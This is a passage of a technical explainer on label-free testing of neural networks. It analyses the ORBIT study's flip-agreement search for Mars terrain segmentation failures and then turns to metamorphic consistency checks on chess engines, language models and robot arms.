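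Attaoui and colleagues also tried measuring similarity by the share of pixels that differ. This search produced less varied images than the one using ResNet50's features, with a median feature distance of 11.92 on Mars. In the city, the images from the feature-based search differed slightly more even when compared pixel by pixel.

### How NSGA-II compares candidates

A weighted sum of the two fitnesses would force the tester to decide how much flip agreement a given amount of variety is worth. NSGA-II avoids this by checking whether one candidate dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on both fitnesses and better on at least one. Here are three invented candidates, for which lower is better in both columns:

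| Candidate | Accuracy fitness | Similarity fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.06 |

B dominates C because it is better on both measures. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has the lower agreement and B is less like the images in the archive. No candidate dominates A or B, so they form the first front, and C belongs to the second.

In each generation, ORBIT adds 12 new candidates to the existing 12. NSGA-II fills the 12 places in the next population from the first front, then the second, and so on. If only part of a front fits, it keeps the candidates whose fitness values are farthest from those of their neighbours. This spreads out the fitness values, but similar images can have very different values, so the search still needs the similarity fitness.

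To create new candidates, NSGA-II repeatedly picks two existing ones at random and makes the better one a parent. Crossover then mixes the settings of two parents, and mutation changes some of the results at random.

The penalty for irrelevant images works less well with two fitnesses than it would with one. Suppose an image is 90% sky and looks unlike anything in the archive, so it has an accuracy fitness of 2 and a similarity fitness of 0.03. If every other candidate has a higher similarity fitness, none of them can dominate it, and it stays in the first front. The archive never accepts irrelevant images, so this one keeps looking new. It cannot appear in the final results, but it takes up one of the 12 places and may produce more sky images. A tester can easily fix this by giving irrelevant images a 2 on both fitnesses.

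### What the archive keeps

A population of 12 cannot hold all the failures that a search finds, so ORBIT saves images in an archive and returns them at the end. Attaoui and colleagues add that the archive stops the search from repeatedly returning to the same scenes. Once the archive contains a kind of scene, similar images get a similarity fitness of 2, which pushes the search towards other scenes.

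ORBIT leaves irrelevant images out of the archive. It adds a relevant image if the distance to the closest saved image is above the threshold. If the distance is below the threshold, the new image replaces the closest one only if the new image has a lower accuracy fitness. Otherwise, ORBIT discards the new image.

For example, suppose the distance threshold is 12 and the archive contains image P, with a flip agreement of 0.45, and image Q, with 0.70. The search finds a new image with an agreement of 0.38, at a distance of 9 from P and 16 from Q. The new image is too close to P for the archive to keep both, and its agreement is lower, so it replaces P.

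If the new image had an agreement of 0.50, ORBIT would discard it. The image would be a more promising failure than Q, but ORBIT compares it only with P, the closest image. If the new image were 14 away from P and 16 from Q, ORBIT would add it even with an agreement of 0.95.

The archive may therefore contain images on which the network does well, particularly from scenes where the search found nothing worse. A reviewer with little time should start with the images that have the lowest agreement. A few images may also be closer together than the threshold. If the new image were 9 away from P and 10 away from Q, it would replace P and leave two saved images only 10 apart.

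### The whole search

The following pseudocode combines DESIGNATE's search algorithm with ORBIT's way of generating and scoring images:

```
archive = empty
create 5 random populations of 12 simulator settings
generate and score an image for each setting
population = the one containing the lowest accuracy fitness
update the archive with each image in the population

repeat for 100 generations:
    choose parents from the population
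    create 12 new settings by crossover and mutation
    for each new setting:
        render the view
        translate it into a realistic image
        run the network on the image and its mirror image
        calculate the accuracy fitness
    candidates = population + new settings
    calculate the similarity fitness of every candidate
    update the archive with each candidate
    recalculate the similarity fitness of every candidate
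    population = the best 12 candidates according to NSGA-II

return the archive
```

The search recalculates the similarity fitness because the archive has changed and now contains some of the candidates. The calculation should leave out each candidate's own entry. Otherwise, a saved candidate's closest match is itself, at a distance of 0, and the search penalizes it even though it was new enough to save. The pseudocode published for DESIGNATE does not include this exception.

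Attaoui and Pastore used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population size | 12 |
| Generations | 100 |
| Mutation probability | 0.3 |
| Crossover probability | 0.7 |
| Similarity threshold | 12 |

A run of 100 generations creates about 1,200 images, plus 60 for the starting populations. Each image needs two predictions, so the terrain network runs about 2,500 times.

Attaoui and colleagues took the population size and number of generations from a similar testing tool, and the two probabilities from their own previous work, so another network may need different values. Chance also affects which images a search finds, so Attaoui and Pastore ran each version ten times. A tester can run a few searches from different random starting points and compare their archives.

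### What ORBIT changed from DESIGNATE

ORBIT kept DESIGNATE's search algorithm, similarity fitness and archive. It replaced the two main parts that needed correct masks:

| | DESIGNATE | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the GAN | Correct mask | Rendered image |
| GAN | Pix2PixHD, trained on matched pairs | CycleGAN, trained on unmatched images |
| Accuracy fitness | mIoU between the prediction and the correct mask | Flip agreement or another score that needs no labels |

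Attaoui and Pastore tried three other scores in place of flip agreement. The first replaces the flip with added noise. The second, surprise adequacy, measures how much the neurons' activity on an image differs from their activity on the training images. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, measures how much the network's outputs vary over five runs on the same image, with some neurons randomly switched off in each run.

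When the network is likely to be wrong, surprise and variation are high and agreement is low. The printed formulas use surprise and variation directly as fitness values, so a search that minimised them would look for familiar, easy images. A tester who implements either score should first invert it, for example by replacing a score *s* with 1/(1 + *s*).

### Replacing the simulator with a diffusion model

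Attaoui and Pastore plan to try their fitness functions on images from generative models instead of simulators. A diffusion model, for instance, creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, often guided by a text description. It could generate a Martian landscape without anyone building a simulator. It would not supply a correct mask, but flip agreement doesn't need one. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have steered a diffusion model with flip agreement.

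Existing tools handle missing labels in other ways. *DILLEMA* (2025) changes existing images in ways that should leave their labels correct. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* edits images from a driving simulator and uses an automatic detector to find invalid results. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) is closer to what Attaoui and Pastore have in mind because it generates test images without a dataset of examples and steers them towards chosen failures. People rated its images up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods.

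Diffusion models seem well suited to detailed scenes. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compared three types of generative model, partly through 364 human evaluations. Simpler models were good enough for handwritten digits, but for complex photographs, diffusion models produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong.

Keeping the images valid could be harder than with a simulator, which can only show views of the landscape that its developers built. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) reports that when one algorithm searched for images that compress into small files, many of the results were nonsensical and had little to do with the text description. Genetic algorithms also tended to produce images that looked alike, even in longer runs.

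A search for low flip agreement could fail in the same way, since a terrain network will probably give inconsistent outputs on a meaningless picture and its mirror image. The similarity fitness would not prevent this, because meaningless pictures can differ from one another. The sky rule would also miss most of them. A tester could reject images whose ResNet50 features are far from those of every real Mars photograph, but a strict limit would also reject unusual landscapes, which are some of the most useful images to test.

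## Results on Mars terrain images

The ORBIT study is the fullest test so far of whether searching for low flip agreement finds images on which a network fails. Attaoui and Pastore tested DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, trained for 100 epochs on 16,064 photographs from the AI4MARS dataset. They ran ORBIT ten times with each of four fitnesses that need no labels. They compared the results with those of DESIGNATE, whose fitness uses the correct masks, and random generation, which picks the simulator settings by chance.

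The first comparisons all used images that Pix2PixHD generated from the simulator's masks, so Attaoui and Pastore could calculate each image's true mIoU from the same masks.

### The noise, surprise and dropout fitnesses

The noise fitness works like flip agreement, but compares the masks for an image and a noisy copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

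Surprise adequacy is the distance between the neurons' activity on an image and their activity on the training image with the most similar pattern.

Monte Carlo dropout compares five runs on the same image with different neurons switched off. If *P*ₜ(*p*) is the output at pixel *p* in run *t*, and *P̄*(*p*) is the average over the five runs, the score for an image with *N* pixels is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \frac{1}{5} \sum_{t=1}^{5} \left(P_t(p) - \bar{P}(p)\right)^2.$$

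This is the variance of the five outputs, averaged over the pixels. Attaoui and Pastore chose dropout over an ensemble of separately trained networks because an earlier study found that the two perform similarly when failures come from scenes that are rare in the training data. Dropout also requires training only one network.

### How badly the network did on the images

These are the true mIoU values for the images that each method produced. Lower is better for the tester, because it means worse predictions.

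| Method | Images per run | 5th percentile | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 740 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Noise | 865 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Surprise adequacy | 649 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Dropout | 791 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| DESIGNATE | 764 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Random | 1,031 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The flip search had the lowest value in every column. Its lead over noise and surprise adequacy was clearest among the worst images. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that failures with an mIoU below 0.10 might be the most critical. About 5% of the flip images, or 37 per run, scored 0.08 or less.

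Â12 compares the two methods. It is the probability that a random image from the flip results has a higher mIoU than a random image from DESIGNATE's, with a tie counting as half. Â12 was 0.45, so the network did worse on the flip image about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the two methods were equally good.

Under the convention the study follows, an Â12 between 0.44 and 0.56 is negligible, one from 0.36 to 0.44 is small, and one of 0.29 or less is large. The Â12 of 0.45 is therefore negligible, though close to the cutoff for a small difference. The two medians differ by 0.06, but scores within each method vary much more than that. Half of the flip images scored between 0.29 and 0.63, so many were easier for the network than a typical DESIGNATE image. Still, the flip search did at least as well as the search that used correct masks. Against random generation, its Â12 was 0.31, a medium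 difference.

The difference between flip and DESIGNATE was statistically significant (p < 0.01). But the test treated every image as a separate observation, and with more than 7,000 images per method, even a tiny difference will be significant. Images from the same run are also related, because the search creates new ones from the settings of earlier ones. Comparing the ten medians for flip with the ten for DESIGNATE would show whether the lead is larger than the variation between runs.

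DESIGNATE minimises the true mIoU directly, so it would be surprising if flip agreement were a better guide for the search. Flip agreement's lead may be due to chance, or it may happen to steer the search through more varied failures. Either way, the result supports the more modest claim that this search lost little by not using labels.

Dropout did hardly better than random generation, with an Â12 of 0.47. Attaoui and Pastore write that all four label-free searches performed significantly better than random. For dropout, the difference is statistically significant but negligible in size by their own convention.

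### Comparing generated images with real photographs

Random generation is a weak baseline because its images were easier for the network than real ones. The network's median mIoU was 0.44 on both the real test photographs and the flip images. The real photographs had a lower 5th percentile (0.01) and a higher upper quartile (0.77) than the flip images. The flip search therefore found images that were hard by the standards of this simulator and image generator, but typically no harder than the photographs the engineers already had. It could still be useful if it found different kinds of failures. An expert could check this by comparing the worst generated images with the worst real ones and listing the types of error that appear only in the generated set.

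The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, because the labels differ. MarsSim's masks come directly from the simulated scene, while the AI4MARS experts marked only the areas they were sure about. Swan and colleagues report that some test images had only a small fraction of their terrain labelled.

They also trained a DeepLabV3 network on AI4MARS, and it classified more than 96% of the labelled test pixels correctly. An average mIoU of 0.49 for the same network design looks very poor by comparison. Much of the gap could come from stray pixels assigned to a class that is absent from the image, which can halve the image's mIoU. A search that lowers the mIoU from 0.64 to 0.44 may therefore have found images where the network missed boulders, or images with more stray pixels. Reporting the overlap for each class, especially big rocks, would show which.

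The scores may also include failures on distant terrain and sky, which the rover did not need the network to classify. Swan and colleagues removed all labels for terrain more than 30 metres from the rover, so the network never learned what to output there. A simulated view can show distant hills, and up to 70% of it can be sky. If the study scored those pixels, recalculating the scores for only the nearest 30 metres would exclude these failures.

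A low mIoU can also mean that the test images are unrealistic. In the DESIGNATE study, Attaoui and colleagues ran a version of the search on the simulator's raw renderings, without a GAN. The median mIoU was 0.32, lower than for any method in the ORBIT study. The network failed on these renderings mostly because they did not look like Mars. Training it on them lowered its average mIoU on real photographs from 0.49 to 0.47, while training it on images from the full version of DESIGNATE raised it to 0.53.

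### Which search found the most varied images

To measure diversity, Attaoui and Pastore took each image's ResNet50 features and found the distance to the most similar image from the same method. These are the medians:

| Method | With Pix2PixHD | With CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise adequacy | 13.37 | 12.84 |
| Noise | 13.01 | 12.67 |
| Flip | 12.94 | 12.75 |
| Dropout | 12.87 | 12.68 |
| DESIGNATE | 12.77 | not tested |
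| Random | 5.88 | not tested |

In the first comparison, surprise adequacy produced the most varied images, but the difference from the flip fitness was small (Â12 = 0.62). With CycleGAN, surprise adequacy had the higher median diversity and flip the higher average, with an Â12 of 0.50. According to the study's abstract, the flip fitness maximises diversity, but the conclusion at one point states that surprise adequacy does.

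All the searches have medians only slightly above 12, the archive's distance threshold, as any search that uses the archive would. The random images have a low score of 5.88, mainly because they did not pass through an archive. The number of images also affects the score, because a smaller set leaves more room between neighbours. Surprise adequacy returned the fewest images.

A fairer test would pass the random images through the same archive, using flip agreement to choose which of two similar images to keep. If the result were as varied and as hard for the network as the flip search's archive, the filtering would explain the improvement, and the engineers could skip the search. To compare the fitness functions with one another, the tester could draw the same number of images from each archive before measuring the distances.

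### Retraining the network on what the searches found

Attaoui and Pastore next added the images from one run to the original training data and trained the network for another 100 epochs, repeating this for all ten runs of each method. As a control, they trained the network for 100 more epochs on the original data alone. The table gives the mIoU on the real test photographs, where higher is now better.

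| Training | 5th percentile | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Original data alone | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| With flip images | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| With noise images | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| With surprise adequacy images | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
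| With dropout images | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| With DESIGNATE images | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| With random images | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Most of the gain in the 5th percentile came from the extra training. Training further on the original data alone raised it from 0.01 to 0.17, and using the flip images raised it to 0.20. The flip images also added 0.03 to the median.

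The network also got worse on the images it had handled best. The upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.67 after extra training with the flip images, and to 0.63 after extra training on the original data alone, so the extra training probably caused the drop and the flip images probably reduced it. Engineers might accept this trade-off if the worst predictions are the dangerous ones, but they should first check whether shorter or gentler training avoids it.

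To evaluate the retrained networks, the study compares two networks at a time on the same test images. It ranks the differences in mIoU by size, then calculates the share of the total rank that comes from images on which the first network did better. As with Â12, 0.5 means no difference, and Attaoui and Pastore apply the same cutoffs. The network retrained on flip images scored 0.54 against the one retrained on random images and 0.53 against the one retrained on the original data alone. Both differences are negligible by the same cutoffs that make flip and DESIGNATE equivalent in testing. DESIGNATE's advantage over flip in retraining is barely large enough to count as small.

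The earlier DESIGNATE study is another reason to doubt that the flip images had special value. It also tested DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar images where the network gets one right and the other wrong. A version with a GAN produced fairly easy images, with a median mIoU of 0.60. Retraining on them still gave a median of 0.50 and a 5th percentile of 0.20, the same as retraining on the flip images, so the difficulty of the images does not seem to matter much for retraining.

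Achieving these gains in practice would also take more work than in the experiment, where the simulator supplied the masks. Without them, someone would have to label about 740 images, which would take around 125 hours at the rate for COCO's everyday photographs, or 1,110 hours at the rate for Cityscapes street scenes.

Attaoui and Pastore's 966 test images may also include only 322 distinct photographs. *Mixed-domain Training Improves Multi-Mission Terrain Segmentation (2022)* used 322 expert-labelled test images from Curiosity, and the public release has three versions of the expert labels, which differ in how many experts had to agree. Since 966 is exactly three times 322, Attaoui and Pastore probably counted each photograph three times. This would not necessarily bias the averages much, but it would make the p-values too small.

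Two measurements would show whether the gain of 0.03 is real. One is the spread of scores among the ten networks retrained on flip images, compared with the spread among ten networks retrained on the original data from different random starts. The other is the result on a single version of the 322 photographs.

### Images generated without correct masks

The runs with CycleGAN are closest to how a tester would use ORBIT, because no part of the search needs correct masks. They are also the hardest to evaluate. MarsSim's masks may not match the images CycleGAN generates, so Attaoui and Pastore did not calculate the true mIoU for these images.

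The searches reached similar fitness values with both generators. For flip, the median agreement was 0.48 with Pix2PixHD and 0.47 with CycleGAN, a negligible difference. For noise, the medians were 0.18 and 0.17. This shows that the network's outputs were about equally consistent on both kinds of image, but not that it was wrong about as often. If CycleGAN produced odd textures that the network labelled as rock in one orientation and sand in the other, flip agreement would fall for a reason unrelated to real terrain.

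Attaoui and Pastore also checked whether the searches covered the same kinds of scene. They grouped the simulator's masks by similarity and counted how many images in each group came from each generator. The flip runs produced 26 groups. Two contained only images from Pix2PixHD, but the researchers inspected both and judged them not really different from the others. The generators' images were distributed differently across the groups, so the generator did affect which scenes the search found more often.

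Grouping the masks instead of the images avoided the tendency of image clustering to sort pictures by colour rather than content. But the masks describe the simulated scene, not the image CycleGAN produced from it, so an image that had lost its only rock would still count as a scene with a rock. A person could compare a sample of images with their renderings and count how often something had disappeared.

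Retraining on the CycleGAN images gave similar results to retraining on the Pix2PixHD ones. With the flip search, the median was 0.51, the 5th percentile 0.21 and the upper quartile 0.67. The paired comparison with DESIGNATE gave 0.45, which indicates a negligible difference, so flip images generated without masks came slightly closer to DESIGNATE than those generated with them. Attaoui and Pastore conclude that generating images without masks does no harm.

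Retraining still needs labels, and the paper does not state which ones were used for these images. If they were MarsSim's masks, the network may have learned from some incorrect labels, and a team with a simulator like PANGU would not have such masks. The experiments also had no random baseline with CycleGAN. The four searches had medians of 0.50 or 0.51, so random CycleGAN images might have done just as well.

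The most useful next step would be to have experts label perhaps 100 images drawn at random from the CycleGAN flip archives and another 100 from random CycleGAN generation. The difference in true mIoU between the two sets would show directly whether ORBIT finds failures without access to correct masks.

### Whether flip agreement tracks errors image by image

Attaoui and Pastore do not report how each image's flip agreement relates to its true mIoU. The medians for the Pix2PixHD runs were similar, at 0.48 and 0.44, but the images with the lowest agreement may not have had the worst predictions.

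The medians suggest that the network made many consistent errors. By the triangle inequality, an agreement of 0.48 means that the errors on an image and its mirror image add up to at least 0.52. The median error on the original images was 0.56. If the errors on the mirror images were similar, the total would be about 1.12, roughly twice that minimum. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different images and the agreement comes from a retrained copy of the network.

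Comparing the flip and dropout searches gives indirect evidence that the flip score carries some information. Both searches used the same algorithm, similarity fitness and archive threshold, but the median mIoU was 0.44 for the flip images and 0.63 for the dropout images. The push for variety therefore cannot explain the flip result by itself. But the flip score may only have led the search towards a harder type of scene, such as rocky ground, without identifying the worst images of that type.

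Measuring this would take little work because the random Pix2PixHD images already have correct masks. A tester would only need to run the network on mirrored copies of the images and calculate the rank correlation between agreement and true mIoU, first for all the images and then within groups of similar scenes. The random images are better for this than the archives because the searches removed many of the images with high agreement.

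Much of what this would take is already public. The tool that Attaoui and Pastore presented in *DESIGNATOR* in November 2025 saves each image with its mask, the network's prediction and the fitness values. It offers DESIGNATE and several variants, but a user would have to add the flip fitness. The ORBIT study cites a 46.6 GB data package by Attaoui and colleagues. The package's description covers DESIGNATE but does not mention flip scores.

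### Why flipping did better than dropout

Attaoui and Pastore hypothesize that flipping did better than dropout because disagreement between the two outputs proves that at least one is wrong, while an uncertain output can still be correct. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. High surprise adequacy does not prove an error either, yet surprise adequacy found images with a median mIoU of 0.50.

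The two scores also compare masks differently. Flip agreement weights all classes equally, while the dropout score averages over pixels, so a large area of soil can outweigh a small rock. Since the study judges success by mIoU, a fitness based on mIoU has an advantage. Calculating the dropout score as the average mIoU between the five dropout masks would remove that advantage.

It is also unclear what the dropout search minimised. If it used the printed formula, it would have favoured easy images, which could explain why dropout did little better than random. But Attaoui and Pastore take lower dropout fitness to mean greater uncertainty, which suggests their code reverses the score.

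The reported values don't match the variance of a single class probability either. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, but the median dropout fitness was 0.59 with Pix2PixHD. The code may have transformed the score, summed it over several classes or used class numbers instead of probabilities. AI4MARS numbers soil as 0, bedrock as 1, sand as 2 and big rock as 3, so switching between soil and big rock would count nine times as much as switching between soil and bedrock, which makes no sense for a measure of uncertainty. Checking the code would settle both questions. A tester could then calculate the flip and dropout scores for the same random images with the same network and see which ranks the failures better.

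### Repeating the study on other networks

The experiment tested one network on one task in one simulator. Attaoui and Pastore argue that their findings should generalize because many autonomous systems use segmentation and because DESIGNATE also worked on city streets. But the DESIGNATE study did not test the flip fitness, so its city-street results are evidence only about the search algorithm and the GAN.

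A more accurate network would be a particularly useful test, because the same disagreement score usually produces more false alarms when real errors are rare. *nnMNet* (Lee and Chen, 2026) presents a network for Martian terrain that reached an mIoU of 83% to 88% on three datasets other than AI4MARS. The paper also criticises AI4MARS for inconsistent labels and inaccurate boundaries, which it attributes to crowdsourcing. Its scores are not directly comparable with those in the ORBIT study, because the images and classes differ, but its network is clearly far above the level at which half the images score below 0.44.

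Two of these datasets, SynMars-TW and SynMars-Air, contain about 19,000 and 11,700 synthetic images with exact masks taken from the 3D scenes. Lee and Chen have published their code and trained models. A tester could therefore measure how well flip agreement tracks errors on thousands of images without labelling any. The third dataset, MarsScapes, contains real photographs from Curiosity, which the tester could use to check whether the result also holds outside a simulator.

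## Applying the method where people cannot judge the output: chess engines and robots

Nobody can check a strong chess engine's evaluation of a position the way an expert with enough time can label a Mars photograph, because the engine plays far better than any human. Winning games shows that the engine is strong overall, but not that it judged any particular position correctly. Fluri and colleagues therefore gave equivalent positions to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and checked whether the evaluations matched.

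Leela's evaluation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a win for the player to move, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. With perfect play, the true value is always one of these three numbers, but it is unknown for most positions. The values in between reflect Leela's uncertainty, so small differences between equivalent positions are not surprising.

### Exact symmetries

Two rules of chess depend on the orientation of the board. Pawns move in only one direction, and a king can castle only if it and the rook are still on their original squares. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, the tester can turn the board or mirror it in any direction without changing who should win. Some transformations also work for other positions:

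| Transformation | When it is exact |
|---|---|
| Rotating the board, or mirroring it top to bottom or along a diagonal | No pawns and no castling rights |
| Mirroring the board left to right | No castling rights |
| Swapping the two players' positions | Always |

To swap the players, the tester mirrors the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, exchanges the castling rights and gives the other player the move. Leela scores a position from the perspective of the player to move, so its evaluation should stay the same. If an engine scores every position from White's perspective, the sign of its evaluation should reverse.

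These relations follow from the rules of the game, so every large difference is a real error in at least one evaluation, which is not guaranteed for photographs. In chess, a difference of 0.5 means that at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more, by the triangle inequality. A difference above 1 means that the evaluations have opposite signs, so Leela rates the same player as ahead in one version and behind in the other.

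### How often Leela's evaluations differed

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling, giving both players the same four pieces. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. To test the effect of swapping the players, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games.

They also tried two checks that involve playing a move. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. Playing the engine's own recommended move should not change it much either, although this relation is only approximate because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. These are the shares of positions with a difference above each threshold:

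| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

For rotations and reflections, 0.09% is about 180 positions. Rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, but its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

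Swapping the players rarely caused a difference, probably because Leela's design largely builds in this symmetry. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's input labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, rather than as white or black. The network therefore receives almost the same input for both versions and is likely to make the same mistakes on both. A tester who tried only this swap could easily conclude that Leela's evaluations were almost free of errors. Stockfish, another leading engine, had a difference above 0.1 on 15.3% of the same positions, compared with 0.07% for Leela. The comparison is only rough, because Stockfish more readily reports a win or loss as certain.

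### A genetic search for inconsistent positions

Large differences are rare, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. Its fitness function is the difference between Leela's evaluations of a position before and after a 180-degree rotation. Like ORBIT, the search does not require knowing the correct answers.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 random positions |
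| Generations before a restart | Up to 20 |
| Positions analysed in total | 50,000 |
| Selection | Tournaments, using 10% of the population |
| Crossover | Exchange a pair of pieces between two boards, such as both knights for both bishops |
| Mutation | Move or replace a piece, play a legal move, change the player to move, or turn or mirror the board |
| Leela's search | 1,600 nodes (positions examined) per evaluation |

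They ran the search three times and compared it with the same number of random positions:

| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Search, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Search, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Search, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

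Fluri and colleagues report that the search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. This matches the first run, where the search found about 45 positions with differences above 0.75 and random sampling found about five. The exact ratio is uncertain because random sampling found so few, but in all three runs the search also found at least four times as many differences above 0.5 as random sampling did.

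The search found fewer small differences than random sampling did, which makes sense because it keeps only the most extreme candidates. The random baseline may also have had an advantage here if it took the largest difference over all seven transformations while the search scored only one.

Some of the failures the search found may be duplicates. One of its mutations rotates a board by 180 degrees, which produces the same pair of positions in the opposite order, with the same fitness. The algorithm also has no counterpart to ORBIT's similarity fitness or archive. Anyone repeating the experiment should convert all positions to a standard orientation and count only the distinct ones.

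### Whether a longer search removes the errors

Leela's evaluations become more consistent when it searches more positions, but the improvement is slow. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Their random samples suggest an even slower improvement for rotations and reflections. Between 400 and 1,600 nodes, the share of differences above 0.1 fell from 6.1% to 3.8% for rotations and reflections, and from 2.6% to 1.0% for recommended moves.

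These 2023 results cover one version of Leela, and later work on Stockfish casts doubt on how much such failures matter. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier tests that had found many inconsistent evaluations. They got the same results when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). When they used positions from real games and looked 20 half-moves ahead, the inconsistencies became much rarer. They also searched 200 realistic positions much more deeply, and the inconsistencies stopped beyond some depth in every one.

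One example comes from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At a search depth of 20, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the players swapped, it should have put Black ahead by 0.66, but it gave 2.17. The difference was small from a depth of about 25 onward.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Transforming the board changes this order, which affects the lines of play that the engine explores. When they forced the engine to use matching orders at a depth of 10, 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% of those on positions from real games disappeared. At a depth of 20, only about 10% and 5% did. They call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because fixing the order would slow the engine down without making it play better.

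Stockfish's two evaluations of the Carlsen position still cannot both be right, but the developers have little reason to fix the error if it disappears after a few more seconds of search. Exact symmetry proves that there is an error, but not that it would ever make the engine lose a game. The same objection applies to Fluri and colleagues' rotation tests, since random positions without pawns are rare in real play. The rook move is stronger evidence of a practical problem, because Leela recommended it in a position that players had actually reached.

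A tester could also check which evaluation is wrong. Published tables give the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces, but Fluri and colleagues' random positions have eight. Giving each player three pieces instead of four would let the tester measure how well disagreement tracks the true error.

### Language models as chess and forecasting systems

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), language models did much worse than chess engines at recognising equivalent positions. The study had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate positions written as text. It counted a pair of equivalent positions as consistent if their evaluations differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight. The most consistent model passed on 76% of left-right reflections, but no model passed on more than 10.6% of 180-degree rotations. Five of the six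 models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do.

Many of the failures involved misreading the board. The models wrongly rejected rotated positions as illegal 1,324 times, in 818 cases claiming that one side had more than one king. An average over only the pairs with two ordinary scores would leave these failures out. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals and other missing answers alongside the average difference. The same applies to an image network that crashes or returns an empty mask on a flipped image.

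Hu and colleagues' reflection test also shows how easily a tester can pair positions that are not exactly equivalent. In 349 of the 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the mirrored one could not have. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored similarly, but these 349 were still only approximately equivalent. Excluding positions with castling rights would have avoided the problem.

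Researchers can compare the consistency of forecasts with their accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' probabilities obeyed logical rules, for example that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some rules. This was a comparison between models, so it does not show that inconsistency identifies a model's worst individual forecasts. Adjusting forecasts to make them more consistent did not improve accuracy.

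### Comparing the paths of a robot arm

A robot's output is hard to judge for a different reason. Anyone can see whether a robot has picked up an apple, but it is much harder to define how it should have moved. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. Simulators usually score such models with a programmed check for each task. To pass the check for picking up an object, the robot must lift it at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames. Such a check does not detect collisions, shaky movements or needless detours.

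Valle and colleagues instead compared the arm's path in two runs, using five relations:

| Change to the second run | Expected effect on the path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick" | Almost none |
| Add an object away from the target | Almost none |
| Change the brightness of the light | Almost none |
| Negate the instruction, as in "don't pick the apple" | A clear change |
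| Move the target object | A change in proportion to the move |

They measured the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. It ignores speed, so the distance is zero if a robot hesitates but follows the same path.

The study tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs that had passed the programmed check and made five changed versions of each, for a total of 9,320. Valle and colleagues used three distance thresholds. The percentages below come from their pooled counts:

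| Threshold | Runs that broke a relation | Task failures among these runs | Task failures among the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 77% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.2 m | 48% | 56% | 37% |
| 0.3 m | 25% | 62% | 41% |

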